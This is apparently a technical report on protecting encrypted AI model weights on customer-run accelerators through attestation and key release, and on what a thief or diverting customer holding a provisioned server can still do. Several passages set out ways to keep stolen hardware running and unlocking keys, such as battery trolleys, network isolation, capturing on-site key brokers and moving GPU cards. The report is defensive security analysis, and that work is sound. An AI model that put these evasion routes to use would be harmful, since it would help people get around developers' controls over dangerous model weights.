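# Encrypted model weights on stolen or diverted AI accelerators

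## Encrypted weights, attested chips and how a model key is released

Confidential computing lets software run on a machine without the machine's owner or operator being able to read the data inside it. AI developers have begun to use it to run their models on servers that belong to customers and cloud companies. The developer ships the model in encrypted form, and a separate service releases the key only after checking the chips and software on the receiving server. Suppose a server passes every check, receives the key and runs the model, but a day later is in someone else's hands and disconnected from the network. Can the new holder keep using the model, and if so, for how long?

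The model's weights make the server worth taking. They are the numbers, learned in training, that turn each input into an answer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. The calculations run on accelerators, processors built for this kind of work, which are usually data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). The model key is the cryptographic key that decrypts the weights, and a copy of the encrypted files is useless without it.

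### Why weights sit on other people's machines

Leading developers mostly protect their weights by selling answers through a cloud interface instead of giving customers the model. Many customers dislike this because they have to send their data away. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, relayed a report that large companies were limiting their use of such models, and that air-gapped servers (machines with no link to any outside network) had become vital to some of them. Governments and regulated firms may also want the model inside a particular country. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), customers are asking AI labs to hand over valuable models to run on infrastructure the customers control, including clouds that stay within a country's legal borders.

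The chip maker NVIDIA has published a reference architecture, a design for others to build from, for running proprietary models on customer-run machines. The design's *Introduction* says some customers also want to depend less on metered access and to predict what heavy use will cost them. It says that a cloud interface protects the developer's model, openly released weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing is meant to protect both.

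Even a developer that sells only a model's answers, not its weights, rarely owns all the machines it uses. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM*, a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, that providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral give up physical control of the hardware when they rent accelerators in other companies' data centres. Some developers also want copies of a model close to its users so that answers arrive sooner.

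Commercial versions exist. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a joint offering from Dell and the developer SpaceXAI that protects proprietary weights on customers' premises, and another from the speech company Deepgram and the security firm Fortanix. In October 2026 NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that it lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers at outside cloud companies and enterprises.

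The customers who most want a model on their own premises are often the ones who least want an outside connection. Any safeguard that depends on regular contact with the developer therefore conflicts with their reason for wanting the model on site.

### Protected memory and attestation

A trusted execution environment is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof that it is running the expected code.

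On an ordinary processor, the protected environment is usually a confidential virtual machine, a software computer that runs inside a physical one and whose memory the processor encrypts. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that each virtual machine has its own temporary memory key, and that NVIDIA's GPU protection cannot work without a protected virtual machine on the main processor. A protected server therefore contains two sealed regions, one on the processor and one on the GPU, with encrypted traffic between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe another design, in which only the accelerator can use the model key and the rest of the server just passes ciphertext along. In NVIDIA's two-region design, the model key goes to the virtual machine.

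A remote developer can verify that the sealed region is real, and that the right program is running in it, by combining a few cryptographic techniques.

The first piece is the measurement, which is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file or setting that changes if anyone alters the input. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, measurement covers the whole chain of software that starts the virtual machine, from the bootloader and kernel through the drivers to the program that runs the model. An operator who swaps in a modified driver therefore changes the fingerprint.

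Anyone can send a fingerprint, so the chip signs it with its own private key to show where it came from. The manufacturer issues a device certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. On NVIDIA's GPUs, according to Red Hat (2026), a root of trust on the chip checks the firmware before the operating system can communicate with the GPU, and users can confirm that the GPU is authentic. The signature is reliable evidence only while the private key stays secret. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

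An attacker could still record a valid response and replay it later from a different machine. To prevent this, the checking service sends a nonce, a random value used only once, and accepts only evidence that contains it. In this exchange, called attestation, hardware signs a statement about its identity and software, and someone else checks it.

### One key release, from start to finish

NVIDIA's reference architecture for customer-run virtual machines, last updated on 1 June 2026, has four main roles. The model provider owns the weights, and the platform operator (the customer, or a company working for it) runs the server. A verifier checks the attestation evidence, and a key broker releases the model key if the evidence passes. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* documents a build in which Fortanix supplies both the verifier and the key broker. The test machine is a Dell server with two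 AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs.

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* begins well before the server starts, when the model provider builds and signs the guest image, which is the entire contents of the future virtual machine. The provider encrypts the model files and writes a policy that states which hardware and software may have the key. It then stores the keys and policy in a key-management service. This service may be on the customer's premises, which matters a good deal if someone takes the machine. The image contains little besides the attestation software and the program that serves the model, and the provider disables remote login. The encrypted weights can be included in the image, stored on a disk, or sent over the network after startup. Their location is unimportant at this stage because the host, meaning the machine and operating system outside the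 sealed region, can access only ciphertext.

Next the platform operator sets up the firmware and the host, puts the GPUs into confidential mode, assigns them to the virtual machine and launches the provider's image. The operator cannot read what the image will later decrypt. The hardware measures the software as it loads.

The verifier issues a fresh nonce. A small program inside the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with measurements of the virtual machine, binds all of it to the nonce and sends it to the verifier. Both chips must attest, because if only the processor did, an operator could attach a GPU with its protections switched off and read the weights there.

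The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements and firmware versions that the parties approved beforehand. It rejects stale evidence, revoked credentials, unexpected firmware, an unfamiliar guest image, disabled security features and a GPU in the wrong state. Some of the data it checks against comes from the chip maker and must be available during the check, so NVIDIA advises operators of air-gapped sites to store a copy in advance.

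If the evidence passes, the key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's decision, then sends the model key into the virtual machine over a secure channel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how such a channel can work. The sealed region creates a temporary key pair and places the public key inside the signed attestation, and the key service encrypts the model key with that public key. Only the region that produced the attestation has the private key, so an operator who records the reply or diverts it to another computer cannot decrypt it. Many systems encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second. The service then keeps the second key and uses it to decrypt the first on request.

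Once the software in the virtual machine has the key, it decrypts the weights inside protected memory, passes them to the GPU over the encrypted link and starts accepting requests. This is the last step in the listed flow. Whether the machine must later request permission again is a separate design decision that falls under online check-ins.

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* describes how the architecture should behave when something goes wrong. No key should reach a virtual machine whose firmware, disk image or processor count differs from the approved build. If the key service fails, the workload should "fail closed", which means that it refuses to run when a required check cannot go ahead. If the model provider disables a key, decryption should fail during boot or startup. That refusal happens when a machine requests the key, but the server in the opening example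 had already requested it the day before.

Other companies are building on the same pattern, including the confidential-computing firm OPAQUE. It released an open standard, Weight Custody Manifest, in which a broker seals the key to one attested launch of one workload. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on protected servers at Azure and Google Cloud. However, the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and the 91 checks in the test suite skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. Outsiders can therefore test the protocol logic, but confidence in the hardware has to come from tests on the actual machines.

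### What NVIDIA leaves uncovered

In its *Trust & Threat Model*, NVIDIA promises protection against a host administrator who reads the guest's memory, a thief who copies weights off a disk, and an operator who attaches standard debugging tools. It excludes physical attacks, side channels (leaks through such things as timing or power use), flawed model-serving code inside the virtual machine, and a corrupt administrator of the key service, who could approve the wrong machine.

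The platform operator "stays trusted for availability" because it can cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the virtual machine. NVIDIA says that confidential computing does not defend against denial of service.

This is a reasonable limit for NVIDIA's purposes, because a customer who switches off its own server harms mainly itself. After a theft, though, a holder who wants the model to keep running can block the network so that the developer's messages telling it to stop never arrive. This is a denial of service against the developer's control over the machine, and the architecture leaves it open by design. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* covers scaling up and the labour of building images, but not machines that leave the customer's custody.

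A RAND report, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sorts the protection of model weights into five levels. RAND recommends the top two for models with dangerous capabilities, and at those levels the trusted execution environment must include protection against physical attacks. NVIDIA says its architecture does not offer this protection.

### The isolated holder

In this report, an accelerator is "provisioned" once it has passed attestation and its protected environment has received a model key. An "isolated holder" is someone who physically controls a provisioned accelerator and decides which signals enter or leave it. The holder could be a burglar, a state that seizes a data centre, or the original customer, who has moved the machine somewhere the contract forbids.

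The holder can move the device to another building or country, and can keep it powered or cut and restore the power. They can block or delay messages, or choose which ones get through, without breaking into the device. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the sealed region has no outside connection of its own, and everything it sends or receives passes through programs on the host, which the holder runs. The holder can also supply a false time, so a machine that relies on its surroundings for the date may get the wrong one.

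We assume that the isolated holder cannot read protected memory on the processor or the GPU, forge attestation, or alter the software inside the sealed region while it keeps the key. Published work casts doubt on this assumption. Help Net Security calls physical attacks on confidential-computing chips "real and documented", and Jain and colleagues note that NVIDIA's protected GPUs control access to their memory without encrypting its contents, so someone who probes the hardware could still recover the weights. The assumption is still useful because it separates two problems. The first is a failure of the chip's isolation, which gives the holder readable weights that no expiry date or check-in rule can then protect. The second is what the holder can do with a working machine even if the isolation holds.

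### Copying the weights and running them

Encryption can stop the holder of an accelerator from copying the model while still letting them run it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a host that can run the service but cannot read the model or the data passing through it. The customer paid for this protection, but after a theft the thief becomes the host and can still run the model.

Copying of readable weights is a worse loss than use of the model on isolated hardware. Someone with readable weights can put them on any number of machines, publish them, or retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot reverse this. The isolated holder can serve only as many requests as their fixed amount of hardware allows. They can copy the encrypted files freely but gain nothing from this at present, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may store such files in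 the hope that a key leaks or the encryption breaks later.

Being able to run the model is still valuable. The Dell server in NVIDIA's test build has a reported GPU memory of about 760 GiB. At one byte per weight, a common compressed format, it could hold roughly 800 billion weights before any allowance for working data, so a single stolen server could hold a complete model of several hundred billion weights. The largest models would need several servers, and the thief would have to steal all of them and get them working together. Whoever holds the servers could also use the model's answers to train another model.

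Whether the holder can send requests depends largely on what the developer put inside the sealed region. NVIDIA's *Scope* leaves out authorization and guardrails built into the model server, and the architecture routes customers' requests through an approved gateway that the customer controls. A customer who diverts the chips already has that gateway, while an outside thief would need its credentials or a virtual machine that accepts requests without them. A content filter inside the measured image stays in place after the theft, because altering it would change the measurements and the holder would not get the key at the next release. If the filter is on the gateway instead, the holder can remove it by replacing the gateway.

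The developer might not notice a new user from the requests either. The customer bought this arrangement to keep its inputs and outputs hidden from the developer, so the thief's are hidden too.

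## Where the key is when the hardware is taken

A stolen server stays useful if the holder took everything needed to decrypt the model: the encrypted weights, the model key or some way to get it, and a protected environment that qualifies to receive the key. The encrypted weights are nearly always there, on a disk or in the image. The protected environment is there too, because the holder has genuine chips and the approved software. So whether the server stays useful usually depends on where the key is.

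"What the holder took" may be one server, a rack or a whole building. The table applies the test to the same server, NVIDIA's eight-GPU test build, in four situations.

| Situation | Where the key is | What the holder still needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Running server:** still powered, with the model loaded | In the virtual machine's memory, with decrypted weights on the GPUs | Power, cooling and requests that the software accepts | Nobody, if the holder also has the customer's gateway |
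| **Emptied server:** switched off, and the key was only in volatile memory (memory that loses its contents without power) | Nowhere on the machine | A new key release | The key broker |
| **Self-unlocking server:** switched off, but the machine stores a key it can open by itself | On the machine's own storage | Power and the approved software | Nobody |
| **Captured site:** taken together with its key broker | In the broker's store | Whatever unlocks the broker | The broker's administrators, or nobody if it starts by itself |

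### The running server

The serving program needs the model key only while it loads the weights. After that, the GPUs work from a decrypted copy in their own memory. Jain and colleagues explain that the copy stays decrypted because a GPU reads the weights on every pass through the model, and encrypting the memory would slow every read. Even if a developer could erase the key from a running server, the model would therefore keep running unless the weights were erased too.

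Published accounts disagree about whether newer NVIDIA chips encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the speed and cost of protected processors and GPUs, says that the H100 does not but that the B100, from the later Blackwell generation, does. Jain and colleagues treat both generations as unencrypted. Memory encryption matters to an attacker who probes the memory, but not to someone who has the hardware and just sends it requests.

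The approved software limits what such requests can do. For virtual machines, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* allows incoming web traffic only from an approved gateway. Outgoing traffic may go to the key broker, a software registry, and NVIDIA's source of verification data or a local copy of it. NVIDIA's version for containers (packaged programs that share an operating system) also prohibits administrator shells. The holder can therefore send prompts and read answers, as a paying customer would, but cannot retrain the model.

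Whether the server accepts the holder's prompts depends on how the developer enforces the "approved gateway" rule. If the rule is a firewall setting outside the virtual machine, the holder can change it because they control that network. If the software inside accepts requests from a particular network address, the holder can give that address to another computer. A better design requires the gateway to authenticate with a private key and puts the check inside the measured image, where the holder cannot remove it. The holder then needs the gateway's key, which may be on another machine in the same rack.

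None of this hinders the original customer, who runs the gateway. A government that takes over a site and its staff is in much the same position.

A server that produces 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second across many simultaneous requests would produce about 170 million a day, enough to run a sizeable service. The holder could keep this up until something interrupts the machine, so it matters what an interruption erases.

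### What a reset and a power cut erase

According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), when nothing is using a GPU, the driver (the program that controls the GPU) normally shuts down the device's state. In confidential mode, this destroys the secret that the driver and the GPU agreed on at startup, along with the shared keys that protect traffic between them. The GPU will not start a new session until someone resets it, and the reset scrubs its memory.

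NVIDIA recommends that operators turn on persistence mode, in which a small background program keeps the driver from exiting when the GPU is idle. On a server set up this way, the model stays loaded even if a thief leaves the machine idle.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the same process on H100 GPUs. They found that a security processor on the chip can trigger a reset that deletes every session key and wipes the memory before the rest of the computer can read it. NVIDIA's firmware is closed, so they inferred the chip's inner workings from driver activity and patents. Their account of the outcome matches NVIDIA's guide.

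The device identity key and the setting that turns on confidential mode both survive a GPU reset. The manufacturer burns the key into the chip, and the setting can be stored in a small permanent memory chip attached to the GPU. Neither can decrypt a model. They only let the GPU start in confidential mode and prove its identity again.

A GPU reset does not necessarily remove the model key, though, because in NVIDIA's design the key goes to the virtual machine on the main processor. If the virtual machine is still running and the serving program kept its copy of the key, the program can decrypt the files again and reload the GPU without contacting the broker.

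After a GPU reset, the program would normally have to check the GPU again before reloading the weights. In the setup that Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier runs inside the virtual machine and asks NVIDIA online whether the GPU's certificates are still valid. A holder who has cut the network could fail that check, unless the software skips it or a local copy of the data is available. A developer who wants the holder to have to return to the broker after any GPU reset can make the program erase the model key as soon as the weights have loaded.

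Cutting power to the whole server affects both places that hold the key. The processor loses the virtual machine's temporary memory key when it loses power, so any data that lingers in the memory modules is ciphertext that nobody can decrypt.

A GPU's memory chips can hold their contents for seconds or even minutes after the power goes, and on an H100 those contents include readable weights. To use them, a thief would have to read the memory inside the chip's package before it fades. Gu and colleagues describe such probing as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Anyone who cannot break into the package loses both the key and the weights when the power is cut.

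### The emptied server

After a power cut, a server with no stored key still has the encrypted files and chips that can authenticate themselves. The holder can rerun the model only if the key broker releases the key again.

The stolen server will pass the broker's technical checks because its hardware is genuine, it runs the approved software build, and its answer to the verifier's nonce is fresh. These checks don't establish who controls the building the server is in.

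The holder therefore needs to connect the server to a network only long enough for it to attest and receive the model key. The server can then run offline. The broker will refuse the key only if its policy includes something that distinguishes this server from a legitimate one, such as a report of the theft, which a customer who has quietly moved the machine to a forbidden country will not file.

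Even so, the developer is much better placed with an emptied server than with a running one. To stop a running server, the developer has to get a message through a network that the holder controls. An emptied server stays useless until the broker sends it the key, so the developer can shut the broker down or tell it to refuse that customer, and the holder cannot block the decision.

### The self-unlocking server

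Operators have a practical reason to give up that advantage. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by a company that sells key-release systems, points out that memory keys are temporary and machines often restart, so a service needs a secret that survives reboots. The company's solution is to fetch the secret from a broker after each attestation. A machine that cannot reach a broker has to keep the secret nearby, or someone has to bring it by hand at every restart.

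The usual way to keep the model key with the hardware is to seal it, which means encrypting it so that only a particular chip or host can decrypt it. The hardware recalculates the unlocking key from a secret inside itself. An operator might also encrypt the model key with a password and leave that password in a startup script. In either case, the server can start up and answer requests without outside help.

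This is the most convenient kind of server to steal, because the thief can switch it off, move it anywhere and restart it as often as they like. A sealed key works only on the original hardware and usually only with the approved software. The thief therefore cannot move the key to a better machine or alter the serving program, but they can still use the model on the stolen machine.

A server counts as emptied if it stores only a password or certificate that identifies it to the key broker, because whoever holds the server can request the model key but still needs the broker to release it. The same is true if the developer splits the model key and keeps one part at a remote service.

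The key-release steps NVIDIA lists do not include the virtual machine writing the model key to permanent storage, so a server that follows them exactly loses the key when the power is cut. If an operator adds a stored key to keep the server working through network outages, a thief also has a way to unlock the model without the key service. This defeats the rule that a server should fail closed when the key service is unavailable.

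### Occupying the site or moving the machine

An unplugged server may be useless, so a thief has a reason to move it while it is running. Police face the same problem with encrypted computers, because the key that unlocks the disk is often in memory and disappears when the power goes off. Forensic suppliers sell kits that switch a running computer from the wall socket to a battery without interrupting it. In 2013, FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library and took his laptop while it was open and logged in.

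A thief could keep a single server running while moving it. Data-centre servers generally have more than one power supply, so the thief could connect one to a battery on a trolley before unplugging the others. The eight GPUs in NVIDIA's test build can draw up to about 600 watts each, or nearly 5 kilowatts in all, but idle GPUs use a small fraction of that. The server would also have to stay cool, and a jolt or crash would clear its memory.

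A rack built as one machine is much harder to move. NVIDIA's current example, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors into what NVIDIA calls a unified security domain. Its 2024 predecessor, the GB200 NVL72, weighs well over a tonne and draws about 120 kilowatts under load, roughly as much as a hundred American homes use on average. Liquid carries away most of the heat, so a thief would also have to disconnect the coolant supply and connect another before the chips shut themselves down. The newer rack is unlikely to need less power or cooling. Leaving the chips idle would reduce both, but the thief would still have to take the whole rack, because a model spread over 72 GPUs does not work with half of them.

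Someone who takes over the building has none of these problems. The power and cooling keep working, the gateway is on the premises, and the server doesn't need to restart. The occupier could be a government, a creditor, or a cloud company in a dispute with the developer.

Removing a server therefore tends to clear the keys from its memory, while occupying the site leaves it running. A simple defence is for staff to cut the power when intruders arrive. If the site stores no keys, the intruders then have to get them from the broker.

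Hardware could do the same thing automatically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests research on memory that wipes itself when tampered with, and on protective enclosures for a chip, a server or a rack. An enclosure that detects an intrusion could delete the model weights and keys. Adapting existing designs may take substantial work, according to the report, partly because these enclosures have to let out much more heat than the ones around ordinary computers. They would detect someone who opens the enclosure, but not an occupier who leaves it shut and keeps sending prompts.

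### When the key broker is on the premises

NVIDIA's key-release flow assumes that the key-management service is on the customer's premises. Fortanix's *Confidential AI for AI Model Owners* offers a hardware security module, a hardened device that stores keys and controls their use, either on the customer's premises or as a remote service. That choice determines whether a thief who takes all the hardware at the site also takes the source of the key.

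The broker alone is not quite enough, because checking a GPU requires data from its manufacturer. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a verifier that collects and compares the evidence on the customer's machine but contacts two NVIDIA cloud services. One supplies the reference measurements for approved drivers and firmware, and the other reports whether a certificate has been revoked. On a disconnected network, those requests time out. A site with its own broker and this verifier could keep a loaded model running, but it could not complete a new check without reaching NVIDIA.

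NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, an on-premises attestation service that removes that dependence by caching the reference values and certificate status locally. NVIDIA recommends it for air-gapped systems and for places with strict data sovereignty rules, and customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. A site that runs Trust Outpost and its own key broker has every component of a key release on the premises.

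Someone who captures such a site can restart its servers whenever they like and may be able to add more. If the release policy accepts any GPU of an approved model with approved software, the captured broker will also give the key to new machines bought elsewhere. The holder is then limited by the release policy and how much more hardware they can buy, whereas in the other three situations they are limited to the hardware they took. The cached certificate data may eventually become too old for the verifier to accept. NVIDIA's container template includes a check with expired data among the tests that should fail.

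The holder's remaining difficulty is the broker, which will answer requests as before while it stays powered. After a power cut, some hardware security modules wait for administrators to present smart cards or passwords, and others start unattended. Confidential AI's design puts the broker in its own confidential virtual machine, but the same question arises there because the broker's store also needs a key after a restart.

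The chain always ends with a person, a chip or a remote service. A remote service can withhold the key. If a chip unlocks the broker automatically, the whole site unlocks itself. If the chain ends with a person, the holder needs that person's help, which a government can compel. The person may also work for the holder. When the customer diverts the hardware, the administrator of the key service is the customer's own employee.

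### Sites that are offline by design

Some customers buy a site because it can run without any outside help. A classified facility cannot let its machines contact a company's server. A government that buys "sovereign" computing wants its services to keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws or is ordered to stop. Many of these sites are therefore set up from the start to run without the supplier, as a captured site would have to.

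Developers are already willing to place valuable commercial models on isolated machines. In 2024 Microsoft placed OpenAI's GPT-4 in a cloud for US intelligence agencies that has no connection to the internet. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research. These examples do not establish whether the machines use the key-release design described here, and the owner's guards and vetted staff may provide most of the protection.

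Software suppliers treat offline operation as a routine installation option. DataRobot's *NVIDIA NIM appendix*, part of the manual for a commercial AI platform, includes a script that prepares a local store of models for machines without internet access and a guide to errors in that setup. These materials don't show how well the weights are protected.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for a much stricter kind of site, intended to protect trained models from the most capable states. The design divides the facility into separate systems and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. A one-way link cannot carry a challenge out and an answer back, so a site that relied on diodes for all outside contact could not use an ordinary online check-in. Its security would depend on preventing anyone from seizing the building.

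A developer cannot easily give this kind of customer a remote off switch, because the customer is paying for a system that outsiders cannot turn off. So the developer has to decide before delivery which model to send, whether the key should expire, and how tightly to limit the hardware that the local broker may approve.

### Secure weight modules

A proposed "secure weight module" would store the weights and do all the computation behind a tamper-resistant boundary. Outsiders could interact with it only through a small set of permitted operations, mainly submitting an input and receiving an answer. After interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked these modules eighth in importance among the field's priorities.

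The proposal removes most of what an attacker could exploit in a GPU server. The module would have no operating system, driver or general-purpose instructions. Its memory would have a write-once area for the weights and a separate area for inputs and results, with fixed pathways that keep weight data from leaking between them. If someone tried to open it, it would detect the attempt and erase its secrets. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to 4 years for tamper resistance against the best-resourced states, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production.

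A stolen module that nobody tries to open, though, would contain everything needed to run the model: the weights, the processor and a query interface. The proposal leaves open whether the write-once area keeps its contents without power. If it does, the module is a smaller, more portable self-unlocking server. If it doesn't, the holder would need the developer to reload the weights after a power cut.

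Gekker and colleagues treat key management, including who creates, holds and replaces the keys, as unfinished work. Their list of what a successful module needs includes secure updates, acceptable speed and protection against copying the model through its answers, but not an expiry date or a required check-in. The only trigger they describe for erasing secrets is tampering, so theft or diversion alone would not erase them.

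Some of their proposals would still limit a thief. A module could return only the most likely next words instead of full probabilities, withhold the model's reasoning, or add noise to its answers, all of which make it harder to train a copy. It could also check for patterns of questions that suggest copying, but an isolated module cannot report them to the developer, so it would have to slow down or stop by itself.

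The module would make it much safer to assume that the holder cannot read the weights. It would do little to stop the holder from continuing to use them unless its designers add a rule for when use must end. They would have to choose that rule early, because the module's protection depends on hardware whose permitted operations are hard to change after delivery.

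## Binding the key to particular chips, hosts and sites

Binding a model key limits the machines it works on, and so limits what a thief can do with it. Suppliers use the word for several arrangements. A key can be bound to a class of machines, so that it works on any genuine chip running the approved software, or to a single chip. Host binding ties the accelerator to a particular server. Site binding makes the server depend on something that stays in the building.

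The table shows how each arrangement fares in the four situations that can follow a theft.

| Binding | Running server | Emptied server | Self-unlocking server | Captured site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class** | Keeps running | Restarts if the broker answers, and so does any similar machine | The broker's rule plays no part | The broker also serves new machines |
| **Chip** | Keeps running | Restarts if the broker answers and still lists the chip | Restarts freely on that chip | The broker serves listed chips only, if the holder cannot edit the list |
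| **Chip and host** | Keeps running | As for a chip, but only as a complete server | Restarts freely as a complete server | The broker serves listed servers only, on the same condition |
| **Site** | Keeps running | Restarts only with help from the site | Cannot unlock itself away from the site | Restarts, unless part of the key is elsewhere |

The four bindings take effect when a machine requests the key or opens a stored copy. A running server has already done one of these, so none of the bindings interrupts it.

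### Any genuine chip with approved software

The key release that Confidential AI sells is a form of class binding. Its broker gives the key to any workload that proves it is inside a protected environment and running a specific version of specific code. The broker's rules are much stricter for software than for hardware, and it refuses the key even to the same program started with different settings.

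NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can report about a GPU after checking its evidence. A class rule needs only a few of these items: the hardware model and whether the measurements match the reference values, secure boot is on, and the debugging facilities are off. Two GPUs of the same model with the same firmware produce identical values for these items.

This suits operators, because a spare can replace a failed server without the developer's approval. But the holder could also use a newly bought machine as the spare, as long as the broker still responds to requests. The holder can also copy only the encrypted files and set them up on other qualifying machines. A class-bound key therefore protects the weights from being read but doesn't limit how many machines can use them.

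### How a broker recognises one chip

To limit the rule to particular devices, the broker needs an identifier that the holder cannot copy to another device. NVIDIA's list includes a "universal entity ID" for each GPU and the status of the certificates behind its attestation report. The verifier accepts the ID only as part of signed evidence, so learning an approved GPU's ID does not help a thief.

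AMD's processors put a chip identifier in the attestation report, and each chip has its own certificate. Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* explains how to install that certificate on a machine without internet access. An administrator generates a description of the exact certificate the host needs, downloads the certificate on a connected computer and carries it back. The protected environment then sends the certificate with the attestation report, so a key manager can identify the chip without contacting AMD.

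Intel identifies a platform instead of a single chip. According to *Services to Meet Today’s Heightened Security Demands*, Intel's registration service handles root keys that all the processors on a platform share. A server with two Intel processors has one identity, which either of two numbers can represent. The Platform Provisioning ID appears in the certificate that accompanies an attestation. The newer Platform Instance Identity changes if the operator does a factory reset of the platform's security keys.

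A broker can compare any of these identifiers with an allow-list. Contrast, a confidential-computing product from Edgeless Systems, lets the administrator list allowed chip IDs and checks the identifier in AMD's report against them. The same configuration sets minimum firmware versions, so a listed chip with old firmware still fails.

An allow-list stops the holder from adding machines, but a stolen machine already on the list can still get the key until somebody removes its entry.

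If the local administrator can add entries to the list, whoever captures a site can force the administrator to add new GPUs. The developer can prevent this by signing the list and having the broker reject any version without that signature, provided the check is part of the broker's own measured software. A captured broker will then keep serving the site's listed machines and refuse all others.

### Sealing a key to a chip

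An allow-list needs a broker every time the server restarts. Sealing does the same job locally. The hardware derives a storage key from three main inputs:

*storage key = f(chip secret, software measurement, version number)*

Here *f* is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from the storage key to the chip secret. The software encrypts the model key with the storage key, writes the result to disk and discards the storage key. After a restart, the hardware recalculates the storage key.

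Only one device can open the sealed file, because the storage key depends on that chip's secret. The key also depends on the software's measurement, so an altered program, which has a different fingerprint, gets a different key. Hardware generally uses the version number to let newer software derive the keys of older versions but not the reverse, so an attacker cannot reinstall an old, flawed release to open current secrets.

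Support for sealing varies between platforms. AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, lets the guest request a derived key and choose which inputs go into it, including the launch measurement, the guest's version number and the firmware version. Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, has offered a similar instruction for about a decade. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel using that instruction to derive the key that certifies a platform. Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, launched without an equivalent for its guests, so developers who want to rely on sealing there should check whether their processor and firmware support it.

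A server can also seal a key with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records measurements of the software that started the machine. The TPM releases the key only if the measurements match the expected values. However, an ordinary TPM releases the key to the host, which the operator controls. To keep the model key from the operator, the protected virtual machine has to unseal the key itself or use a TPM that the host cannot read.

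In NVIDIA's design, the broker sends the model key to the virtual machine, not to the GPU, so an operator who adds sealing would normally seal the key to the processor. The sealed key then depends on that one processor, while the GPUs only have to pass whatever check the software inside the virtual machine makes. If that check accepts any genuine GPU of the right type, the holder can replace a failed GPU and still use the key.

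*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes a small offline implementation of chip binding on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and similar devices. The model's distributor burns a secret into the chip's fuses, where only the protected environment can read it. Software in that environment derives a decryption key from the secret, checks the distributor's signature and runs the model. The key does not depend on a measurement of the software, so the device relies on secure boot to keep out unapproved programs.

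The design uses local secrets because an earlier system, which released keys after remote attestation, did not suit devices that start up without an internet connection. The proof of concept ran a model that recognises handwritten digits. In a separate test with an image classifier, each answer took about 6 per cent longer. The digit model is tiny compared with a modern language model, but the key management would work the same way at any size.

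Vandenberghe and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to steal the model and who controls everything outside the protected environment once the device is set up. Their security goals are to keep the model and the other protected software confidential. The device is designed as a server that unlocks itself, and the goals do not include stopping the attacker from running the model indefinitely.

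### Pairing the GPU with its host

The RTX PRO 6000 GPUs in NVIDIA's test build are removable cards, so a thief might take eight of them and leave the heavy chassis behind. If the broker checks only that the processor belongs to an approved class and that the GPU is on a list, the thief can put the cards in a similar server and request the key again.

Host binding closes this gap by having the broker release the key only if a listed combination of a particular processor and particular GPUs provides evidence together. The check is complicated because the evidence comes from different manufacturers' chips. When the security company CENSUS evaluated Intel-protected virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, it used Intel's attestation service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. To verify a pair, a broker has to combine the two results and make sure that both refer to the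 same machine at the same moment.

A shared nonce shows that both pieces of evidence are recent, but a dishonest host could still fetch one of them from another machine. A stronger method puts a hash of one report inside the other. Phala, which sells confidential cloud computing, does this with an Intel attestation report and a report from Google's virtual TPM. The key service verifies each signature, then checks that the TPM's report contains the hash of the Intel report. For GPUs, the software inside the protected virtual machine can collect the GPU's evidence over its own encrypted link and include a hash of it in the processor's report.

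NVIDIA's list of claims also has an optional entry for the physical links between GPUs and NVSwitches, the chips that connect GPUs to one another. A verifier could use it to confirm that the GPUs are still wired together as they were at installation.

Pairing defeats someone who steals cards or disks. A holder who removes the whole server keeps every part of the pair.

### Why host binding travels with the machine

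A sealed key stops working when someone moves the file to another machine, but not necessarily when someone moves the machine itself.

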